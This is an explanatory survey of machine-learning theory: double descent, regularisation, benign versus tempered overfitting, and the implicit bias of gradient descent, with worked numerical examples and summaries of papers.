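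The curve-fitting example from Lavie and colleagues shows a related benefit of unequal features. The higher-degree polynomials are smaller on average, so they need larger coefficients to have the same effect. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies on low-degree polynomials and uses the others sparingly, mainly to fit what the low-degree ones cannot. Test error depended heavily on the number of polynomials when that number was below the threshold, but almost any number well above the threshold worked.

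These explanations may not carry over to deep networks. Hastie and colleagues point out that the mathematical link to linear models holds only when training barely changes the network's weights, whereas most networks learn their own features. There is some evidence that variance is responsible in networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks, which reduces variance, helped most near the threshold. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) cites work by Brady Neal and colleagues that attributes the similar pattern in neural networks to variance falling as the networks widen.

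### Was the U-shaped curve wrong?

Researchers knew about the peak long before it had its present name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data, varying the number of examples while keeping the model the same. In 1990, Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, proving that in certain settings the solution improves on either side of the point where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. Robert Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000. Some of the early papers also showed that the peak isn't universal, since it didn't appear for linear support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between classes.

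Belkin and colleagues suggest that the second descent was missing from textbooks because classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, and statisticians who used more flexible methods nearly always regularised them.

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the examples outside deep learning never contradicted the U-shaped curve, because those experiments change how they add parameters partway along the horizontal axis. The clearest case is a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average of each group. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree. When the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, while adding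 trees only lowered the error. By switching from leaves to trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

A similar but less obvious switch happens in linear regression. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary regression on n combinations of the features that don't depend on the targets. Adding features improves these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

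To put all the methods on one scale, Curth and colleagues count effective parameters. Each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of the training targets, Σ cᵢ(x)·yᵢ, and the count is

effective parameters = n × the average over inputs x of Σ cᵢ(x)²

A model that averages its k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so with n training examples it has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 for k = 1 and 1,000 for k = 10. For linear regression beyond the threshold, the number of effective parameters measured on the training inputs is always n, because each prediction equals that example's own target. Measured on new inputs, the number falls as features are added. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number measured on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression all became U-shaped.

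The second descent is still real for anyone who chooses a model by its number of parameters. The result also follows partly from how the effective count is defined. If the weights cᵢ(x) are fixed, the variance of a prediction is the noise variance times Σ cᵢ(x)², so the effective count is a rescaled variance. It has to fall when variance falls, as happens in the second descent. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and suggest looking for hidden changes of axis there next.

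*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports double descent in a deep network (a ResNet) and in a linear model with random features. In each, a measure called effective dimensionality closely followed the second descent. This measure uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how many directions in parameter space the data determine. Curth and colleagues had objected that a measure of this type can't explain double descent in linear regression, because there it doesn't fall once parameters outnumber examples. The two papers therefore disagree about whether such a measure explains double descent in general.

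### How regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay of strength λ. With r = 5 and s = 1, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the best λ gives an excess error of about 1.6 at γ = 0.9 and 2.0 at γ = 1.1, compared with 9 and about 10.5 without the penalty. At γ = 10, where variance was already small, the penalty makes almost no difference. Hastie and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't know r or s can choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after fitting it to the others, and do as well as with the best λ in the limit of large data.

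The penalty can also change which model size is best. In one example with missing features, ridge regression with the best λ had its lowest error near γ = 1, where the unpenalised solution has its highest error.

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove that with unstructured Gaussian features and the best regularisation strength λ, more data never increases the expected test error. They also prove that a larger model never increases it when each model sees a random projection of the inputs. There are exceptions, including a case they constructed with non-Gaussian inputs and uneven noise, where more data still increases the error. They also report that well-tuned weight decay removed the peak in test error in convolutional networks.

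The penalty must have the right strength to remove the peak in test error. In the *Deep Double Descent* experiments, a five-layer network with weight decay still had a peak when 20% of its training labels were wrong. Test error can also fall twice as the penalty's strength changes, so a search over a narrow range of strengths may miss the lower of the two minima.

Early stopping often removes the peak as well, because it prevents the network from fitting the training data exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, a ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels, whose error still peaked as its width grew. Engineers who tune weight decay or stop training at the best moment therefore probably seldom see the peak. It is most likely to appear when they train a network near the threshold size to completion on noisy or difficult labels.

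An explicit penalty isn't always useful far beyond the threshold. In the example with 20 hidden factors, the best λ shrinks to zero when there are many more features than examples, even if the targets are noisy, because the noise in the features already acts much like a ridge penalty.

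## When does fitting noise do little harm?

A model that fits noisy training data exactly has memorised wrong answers, but well past the interpolation threshold this sometimes barely reduces test accuracy. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. An exact fit to noisy data can't have a small generalisation gap, so the useful measure is excess error, which is how far test error is above the lowest possible error.

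### A simple part and a spiky part

In *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) split the fitted function into a simple part and a spiky part, f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ. The simple part, f̂₀, is useful for prediction. The spiky part, Δ, is close to zero almost everywhere, but near each training input it rises or falls just enough for f̂ to match the noisy target. If the spikes are narrow enough, new inputs almost never land on one.

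Kernel smoothing, a method from the 1960s, can produce such spikes. It predicts a weighted average of the training targets within some radius h of the new input. One version gives a training example at distance u·h the weight u^(−a), for some small positive a. This weight grows without limit as u approaches zero, so at a training input the average equals that input's own target, and the curve passes through every noisy point. Elsewhere, the method averages over many neighbours, which cancels much of their noise. The spikes are very thin. With one input feature, a = 0.4 and 100 other training examples spread evenly within the radius, a training example gets half the total weight only if it lies within about 0.000003h of the new input.

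If a is less than half the number of input features and the radius h is well chosen, the method's error shrinks with more data at the best rate any method can guarantee. But the training error is zero for every radius, so it can't be used to choose one.

### Where the noise goes in linear regression

Nobody designs spikes into the minimum-norm solution of a linear regression, so whether it fits noise harmlessly depends on the data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the condition. Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Leaving out the k strongest directions, they define two effective ranks:

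r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both ranks count the remaining directions but give less weight to those with lower variance. If m directions remain with equal variance, both ranks equal m. If two remain, with variances 1 and 0.1, then r is 1.1 and R is about 1.2.

The theorem takes k to be the smallest number for which r_k is at least b·n, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant whose value it leaves open. The first k directions are the strong ones and the rest are weak. If the noise has variance σ², the excess error caused by the noise is of the order of

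σ² · (k/n + n/R_k)

This is both an upper and a lower limit, up to constant factors. If k is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ². The noise therefore does little harm only when there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples.

Suppose there are 100 examples, 5 strong directions and 10,000 weak directions of equal variance. The first term, 5/100 = 0.05, is the usual error from estimating 5 weights from 100 examples. The second term is 100/10,000 = 0.01. To fit the error in one training label, the minimum-norm solution adds a multiple of that input's weak components to its weights. Two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01, so the prediction for a new input includes only about 1% of the memorised error. Because the signs are random, the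 100 contributions partly cancel and add up to about 10% of a typical label error, which is 0.01 of the noise variance when squared.

With only 200 weak directions, the typical cosine is 0.07 and the second term is 0.5. Hastie and colleagues' exact formula for 200 equal directions and no strong ones gives 1, twice as much, so constants matter at this size. Also, r_k is only 2n, so if b is greater than 2, no choice of k qualifies and the theorem shows only that the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

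### What the weak directions do to the signal

Fitting the data exactly also affects how well the model learns the true relationship, because the weak directions act on the strong ones much like a ridge penalty whose strength is the sum of the weak variances. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this self-induced regularisation, because it comes from the data and not from the training procedure. In the example above, suppose each strong direction has variance 1 and each of the 10,000 weak directions has variance 0.0001. The penalty is then 1 and shrinks the strong weights by about 1%. The shrinkage rises to about 9% if each weak variance is 0.001, and to 50% if it is 0.01. Benign overfitting therefore needs many weak directions with a small total variance. The model also fails to learn most of any signal that lies in the weak directions.

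This shrinkage can give an exact fit a high test error even when the data contain no noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study an idealised model in which the target depends on a single strong direction. Suppose this direction has variance 100, 1,000 other directions have variance 1, and there is one training example, with target 1. On a scale where always predicting zero has a test error of 1, the exact fit has a test error of about 0.83. The best multiple of the training input has a test error of about 0.09, but it predicts 10 instead of 1 for the training example. With 50,000 weak directions and 500 examples, the exact fit has a test error of about 0.25. The best linear combination of training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples.

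Benign overfitting is common only if the number of weak directions grows with the amount of data. When there are infinitely many directions and their variances λᵢ are fixed, Bartlett and colleagues find it only in a narrow range of cases. Overfitting is benign if λᵢ falls as 1/(i(log i)^β) with β > 1, but not if it falls as 1/i^1.1. When the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, overfitting is benign for many more patterns of variance, and they regard this as the typical case.

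They also caution that the theorem doesn't apply directly even to very wide networks that behave like linear models, because it assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components, and the features in such networks aren't. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the exact distribution of the data can matter too. When the solution minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data and not for other data, or the reverse.

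### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many methods that fit noisy data exactly perform somewhere between nearly optimal and useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts learning methods into three classes by how their test error changes as the amount of data grows without limit.

| Class | Limit in classification | Limit in regression | Example |
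|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Best possible error | Best possible error | Kernel smoothing with thin spikes |
| Tempered | Worse than the best, better than guessing | Worse than the best, but finite | Nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing | Infinite | Least squares at the double descent peak |

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of training labels are wrong. With enough data, the nearest neighbour almost always has the same true class as the new input, but its label is wrong 10% of the time. If the test labels are equally noisy, the rule errs whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while the best possible error is 0.10. More data can't close this gap, because a closer neighbour is no more likely to have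 the correct label.

Kernel machines can fall into any of the three classes. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if a kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/i^α, the squared error on noisy targets approaches α·σ². For the Laplacian kernel with d input features, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ² with one feature and 0.1σ² with ten. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and its overfitting is catastrophic. Any fixed ridge penalty makes the limit benign. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations with pure-noise targets agreed with it.

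These two kernels had very similar test accuracy in the experiments of Belkin, Ma and Mandal, even with added label noise. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a fixed number of features, which may explain why its result differs from theirs. In the simulations, the Gaussian kernel's error started growing at larger training set sizes when the inputs had more dimensions. The earlier experiments also measured classification accuracy, which depends only on which label gets the highest score.

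### Which class trained networks fall into

Networks trained until they fit noisy labels exactly usually show tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some training labels. As the training set grew, the error on clean test labels settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels, whereas under benign overfitting it would have approached zero. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of label noise eventually added about one point to the test error, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule. They also found tempered overfitting in simpler networks. One three-layer network failed to learn a task in which the correct label was always the same, because a few training labels were wrong.

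Stopping training early, at the best moment, let networks approach zero test error on pictures of the house numbers 0 and 1 as the data grew, even with many wrong labels. In a regression experiment with noise of variance 1, a fully connected network soon came close to the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below 1, which is possible only by fitting noise, its test error rose and then levelled off.

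Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that memorised errors reappear on similar images. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but gave 30% of the cats the label "object", so that 3% of all labels were wrong. A Wide ResNet that fitted these labels exactly classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals, although no label identified which animals were cats. It behaved as if it picked each label at random from the training labels of similar images. A benign fit would have labelled nearly all the test cats correctly, since most of the training cats had the right label. The spikes in such a network are evidently wide enough to affect new images.

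### How much depends on dimension

The spikes that fit wrong labels do less harm when the inputs have many dimensions relative to the number of examples. If n training inputs fill a region with a fixed number of dimensions, each has about 1/n of the volume to itself. A smooth function can pass through a wrongly labelled point only by bending towards it over part of that volume. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and each bend covers a fixed fraction of the volume around its point, the bends together cover that same fraction of a tenth of the region, however large n becomes.

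*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument, measuring smoothness by a norm that adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. For a certain range of these norms, every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum has an excess error that stays above a positive constant, no matter how much data there is. Kernel smoothing avoids this because its spikes are much sharper than such a norm allows. Benign overfitting is therefore possible in low dimensions, though a preference for smooth functions can prevent it.

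Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the type of overfitting in small neural networks depends on the number of input features, or dimension. The correct label was always +1, and a share p of the training labels were flipped. With one feature, the overfitting is tempered, and the error on clean labels lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. The lower limit holds because, wherever five neighbouring inputs all have flipped labels, the network must predict the wrong label throughout at least one of the intervals between them. With many features, the error shrinks exponentially with dimension, provided the dimension grows as a suitable power of the number of examples. Their experiments showed a gradual change between the two. Width mattered little once the network could fit the data, but removing the constants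 added to each unit's input could make the overfitting catastrophic.

Proofs of benign overfitting usually require very high dimension. For shallow networks, most earlier proofs required nearly perpendicular inputs, and therefore a dimension of at least order n² log n for n training examples, which is several million for 1,000 examples. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduces this to order n, and gives conditions under which overfitting is benign and under which it is harmful. For linear classifiers with a constant term, the guarantee in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) requires the total variance of the inputs to grow faster than n^1.5.

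In real tasks, the dimension is usually fixed while the training set grows. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 pixel values per image, so its dimension, counted in pixel values, is far below n. Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which more data first helps and then hurts. For certain kernels with d independent input features, the error from noise is at most of the order of d/n + n/d² when n is between d and d². With 100 features, this bound is about 0.2 times the noise variance for 1,000 examples, but about 1 times the noise variance for 10,000.

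### Attention layers in transformers

Theorists have begun to extend these results to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight to give each piece of the input, or token. They study simplified data in which some tokens carry information about the correct label and the rest are noise. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) identifies conditions under which gradient descent, training both the attention and output weights, fits noisy labels with little harm to accuracy on new data.

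*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) finds three possible outcomes, depending on the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The model may not fit the wrong labels, may fit them and still generalise well, or may fit them and generalise poorly. At a fixed signal strength, reducing the number of examples can move the model from the first outcome to the second.

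*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (2024) finds that overfitting is benign in a simplified vision transformer when the number of training images times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is at least some constant. If the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise, the number of images needed is 100 times that constant. All three analyses concern a single attention layer, so their models are much simpler than deployed transformers.

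### Regression, classification and the noise in real data

Whether an exact fit to noisy data is tempered or catastrophic can depend on how we measure error. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Joshi and colleagues on two-layer networks with one input feature. The minimum-norm fit was tempered under average absolute error but catastrophic under average squared error, which gives much more weight to rare large errors.

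An output that is inaccurate as a regression prediction can still give the right label in classification. If the correct answer is +1 and the model outputs 0.4, the squared error is 0.36, but the label is right. Noise that spreads thinly over all predictions, as in the linear example with 10,000 weak directions, may therefore change almost no labels. Trained networks don't seem to benefit much from this. Their classification error rises about one for one with the share of wrong training labels, whereas the excess error in kernel regression is usually only a fraction of the noise variance. Mallinar and colleagues point out this difference but have no theoretical explanation for it.

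How much fitting noise harms a tempered network depends on how noisy its data are. If its error rises one for one with the noise, 1% of wrong labels lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, which is easy to overlook, while 20% lowers it by about twenty points. The amount of noise can also change which model is best. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025), overparameterised models had the lowest error only when the noise was not too strong.

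In the network experiments above, the researchers added the noise themselves, mostly by flipping labels at random, and used data sets of at most moderate size. The experiments measured how error responds to a known amount of noise, but not how much noise ordinary data sets contain. Human labellers' mistakes may also be concentrated in particular kinds of images, and the cats experiment suggests that a network's errors would then be concentrated in the same kinds. High test accuracy after an exact fit to an ordinary data set is weak evidence of benign overfitting, because a tempered network would do almost as well if nearly all the labels were correct.

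## Does gradient descent pick solutions that generalise?

An overparameterised network has many solutions that fit its training data, and training ends at one of them. If training tends to end at solutions that predict well on new data, although nobody designed it to, it has a helpful implicit bias. Researchers can say exactly which solution gradient descent reaches for some linear models, but for deep networks they have partial results and some experiments that rule out simple answers.

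### Why linear regression ends at the smallest weights

Gradient descent follows the same rule as SGD but computes each step from the whole training set. A linear regression with weights w predicts w·x. With squared error, the gradient for an example with input x and target y is, up to a constant,

(w·x − y) · x

The error w·x − y is a single number, so each example moves the weights only along its own input. If the weights start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the training inputs, so they lie in the span of the data.

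Suppose training reaches an exact fit w. Any other exact fit can be written as w + v, where v changes none of the training predictions and so is perpendicular to every training input. Since w is a weighted sum of those inputs, v is also perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w + v is the squared length of w plus that of v. Every other exact fit is therefore longer than w, so w is the minimum-norm solution. SGD reaches the same solution because the gradient of any batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs.

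In the earlier example, where an exact fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, every gradient descent step moves the weights in the direction of the input (1, 2) or directly opposite to it. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. Weights that start at (2, −1) end at (3, 1), which fits equally well but has a sum of squares of 10 instead of 5. For the new input (2, 1), these solutions predict 4 and 7. In general, gradient descent on a linear regression ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, so large random starting weights leave a random component that training never removes.

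The result also depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. One version changes the weight with the largest gradient at each step. From (0, 0), it changes only w₂ and ends at (0, 2.5), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

Plain gradient descent can reach almost the same point if we write the model differently. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) studied models in which each weight is the square of a trainable parameter. If both weights in the example start at 0.0001 and the steps are very small, training ends near (0.016, 2.49). The gradient for each parameter includes the parameter as a factor, so larger weights grow faster. The implicit bias therefore depends on both the optimiser and the form of the model.

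### Classification and the widest margin

Engineers usually train classifiers with the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. For weights w, input x and a label y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x). If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling it leaves every prediction the same but lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and training never reaches a minimum-norm solution.

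Their direction does settle, however. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps, for almost every data set that a linear model can classify perfectly,

w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that stays bounded

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example an m of at least 1. Its direction is the one with the maximum margin, meaning that the boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Unlike in linear regression, the starting point makes no difference to this direction, and nor does the step size if it is small enough.

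This happens because examples near the boundary come to dominate the gradient. Each example contributes roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with an m of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with an m of 20. As the weights grow, their direction depends more and more on the nearest examples alone.

The direction converges very slowly. Its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 cuts the loss to about a thousandth but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy can keep improving after the training loss is tiny. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured its performance on held-out images:

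| Epochs | Training error | Training loss | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the held-out error fell. Larger weights make the network's predictions more confident, which raises the loss on images it still misclassifies. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate network. But the error fell by only 0.02 points between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, so any growth of the margin after the network fit the training data exactly added very little to its accuracy.

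The theorem applies to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. It also applies to randomly labelled data that a linear model can separate, where the widest margin does not help predict new labels.

### From small norms to low rank

Matrix factorisation is the simplest model that, like a deep network, multiplies the weights of successive layers together. It can fill the gaps in a table of film ratings that has a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Any such table is a matrix, and can be written as a sum of patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The strength of each pattern is called a singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of patterns with non-zero strength. If people's ratings depend on only a few tastes, the matrix has low rank.

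If gradient descent adjusts a matrix's entries directly, starting from zero, the missing entries stay at zero. This is the minimum-norm solution, but it doesn't help predict the missing values. Gunasekar and colleagues wrote the unknown matrix as the product of a square matrix and its transpose, and trained the entries of that square matrix, which amounts to training a two-layer network without nonlinear units. In one experiment, they reconstructed 50 × 50 symmetric matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. Nothing in the model limited the rank, but gradient descent with small starting values and small steps still reconstructed the matrices accurately.

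"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectured that as the starting values and the steps shrink to zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The paper proved this only for a special case in which the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that multiplying any two of them in either order gives the same result.

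Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied products of N matrices. They proved that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

N · σ^(2 − 2/N)

multiplied by how steeply the loss falls as that pattern gets stronger. Compare a pattern of strength 1 with one of strength 0.01 that would reduce the loss just as steeply. With one matrix, both grow at the same rate. With two matrices, the weak pattern grows 100 times more slowly, and with three, about 460 times more slowly. Strong patterns can therefore fit the data before weak ones have grown much, and this effect increases with depth.

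In their experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, products of three or four matrices filled in the missing entries much more accurately than products of two when few entries were known. When many were known, all depths did well. The results also counted against the conjecture, because when few entries were known, the trained matrices had a larger nuclear norm than necessary but were closer to low rank.

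Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where a matrix gets closer to rank 1 only as its norm grows. The 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in its top-right and bottom-left corners, 0 in its bottom-right corner and an unknown value z in its top-left corner. The common matrix norms are smallest when z = 0, which makes both singular values 1. The product of the singular values is 1 whatever z is, so one can shrink only if the other grows. At z = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the matrix is close to rank 1.

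Razin and Cohen proved that for products of two or more matrices, with probability at least one half over random starting values, z grows towards infinity as the training loss approaches zero. Every norm grows with it, so training can't be minimising any of them. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) then constructed counter-examples to the nuclear-norm conjecture itself. They showed that, under some assumptions, training a product of two matrices from infinitesimally small starting values is equivalent to a greedy method for finding a low-rank solution.

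In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a wider theory to grow from solvable cases, including deep linear networks. It is less clear what rank should mean for an ordinary nonlinear network. Razin and Cohen observed a similar bias towards low rank in one kind of nonlinear network, whose outputs correspond to arrays with more than two dimensions. Such a bias improves predictions only if the true relationship has low rank.

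### Which patterns training learns first

A tool called the neural tangent kernel describes how training on one example changes the prediction for another. Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that give how fast the network's output for input x changes with each parameter. The kernel is

K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

With squared error, one small step of gradient descent changes the prediction for x by approximately

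−η · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

so errors on training examples that the kernel treats as similar to x have the largest effect. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Arthur Jacot and colleagues. In sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network behaves like a kernel machine.

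If the kernel stays fixed, each eigenvector of the kernel matrix gives a combination of the training errors that shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. Combinations with large eigenvalues therefore shrink much faster than those with small ones. In the earlier regression with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the true weights were (1, 1), but noise in one target made the exact fit (0, 2). The kernel of a linear model is x·z, and the kernel matrix here has eigenvalues of about 4.2 and 0.0024. The large one belongs roughly to the average of the two errors and the small one to their difference. Starting from zero, the weights quickly come close to (1.00, 1.05), but the remaining move to (0, 2) takes about 1,800 times as long, so stopping early would leave the weights close to the true ones.

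Something similar may happen in larger models, because patterns that many examples share tend to have large eigenvalues, while random label errors are spread across all the eigenvalues. This fits the experiment by Kubo and colleagues in which a large network learned the correctly labelled images long before the wrongly labelled ones. But the exact calculation requires a fixed kernel, and the kernel of an ordinary network can change greatly during training.

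### A signal channel and a reservoir

Litman and Guo allow the kernel to change in their theory. They treat the predictions for all the training examples as a single point in a high-dimensional space, and add up how much training reduced the loss along each direction. The directions along which training reduced the loss form the signal channel, and the rest form the reservoir.

Litman and Guo prove that errors along any direction in the reservoir have no effect on test predictions. For example, suppose two training examples have the same input but targets of 1 and 3. The model must give both the same prediction, so training with squared error settles on 2 and leaves errors of 1 in opposite directions. Their effects on the parameters cancel, so this disagreement can't change the prediction for any other input.

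The paper presents benign overfitting as a case of noise sitting in the reservoir. Strictly defined, however, the reservoir contains only errors that training never removed. A network that fits every noisy label exactly has no such errors left, so it must have memorised the noise through the signal channel. The result about the reservoir can explain why leftover training error does no harm, but explaining why an exact fit to noise is harmless requires a further argument.

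For noise inside the signal channel, that argument compares drift with diffusion. A real pattern moves the parameters in a consistent direction, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to training time T. For a noise direction, with n training examples, batches of b examples and learning rate η, the bound on the effect is a multiple of

T/√n + √(ηT/b)

The term T/√n covers the noise in the training set as a whole, which has a consistent effect, though a small one when there are many examples. The term √(ηT/b) covers random differences between batches, which partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. If training runs 100 times longer, the first term grows 100-fold but the second only 10-fold.

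The comparison assumes that the gradient from a real pattern stays constant during training, but it shrinks once the network has learned the pattern. If training runs long enough, the network can still fit the noise.

The theory also assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters and that the loss is a convex function of the outputs. The bound on noise requires a form of stability, meaning that replacing a couple of training examples has little effect on the gradient along noise directions. This stability condition comes close to assuming that the network doesn't depend much on individual examples, which is a large part of what needs explaining. Uniform stability, a stronger condition, fails for networks that memorise random labels.

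Litman and Guo prove that, for squared error, the changes in the training predictions determine the changes in the test predictions exactly, even if the kernel changes. When they tested this in a network whose kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its original size, the calculated and actual changes in test predictions had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. The calculation uses kernels measured during the same run, including those for the test inputs, so it accounts for what happened in that run but doesn't predict which networks will generalise.

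Their other three tests concern a training rule derived from the theory, which updates a parameter only if its average gradient is large relative to the variation between examples. On a modular arithmetic task, the rule reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. It also needed 2.4 times fewer steps to solve an equation from noisy data. When they fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed, the rule raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641. These results show the rule is useful, but they are only indirect evidence about why ordinary training generalises.

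### Training without random batches

Neyshabur and colleagues' early experiments with small networks suggested that the randomness of SGD's batches is not what steers networks towards good solutions, although many researchers have credited it with doing so. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this on a modern network in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch.

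| Training method | Steps | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise standard settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training, new learning rates | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with clipping, a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping limits how far the parameters can move in one step. The gradient penalty divides the training set into fixed blocks and adds to the loss a multiple of

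the average over blocks B of ‖∇L_B‖²

which favours solutions where the loss is nearly flat for each block separately. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with a finite step size behaves approximately as if it had this penalty built in. Adding it to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, raising accuracy only to 95.81%.

Most of the original 20-point gap arose because the full-batch network trained poorly. With clipping, it reached about the same training loss as SGD, and the gap shrank to about 2 points. Only this remaining gap concerns which solution training finds, and the penalty and higher learning rate together closed it.

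Data augmentation still made these runs partly random, because it altered the images differently each time. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness by preparing ten altered copies of the training set in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, and SGD reached 90.07% after they retuned its settings.

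Networks can therefore generalise well on this task without random batches. Implicit bias may still matter, since the full-batch method needed an explicit penalty to imitate one. The experiments also don't show whether gradient descent itself matters, which researchers have tested by sampling networks at random. Litman and Guo's bound is consistent with full-batch training, because random batches only add to the noise term.

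No single implicit bias seems to account for the results. LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026) summarises work by Maria Matveev and colleagues, who found that the tendencies towards small weights and towards flat regions of the loss can conflict, and that the best performance came from a balance between them.

### How other optimisers change the bias

Engineers train many networks with optimisers other than SGD, and these can lead to different solutions. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, still led to the maximum-margin direction on a simple data set. Adam fitted the same data perfectly but reached a different boundary.

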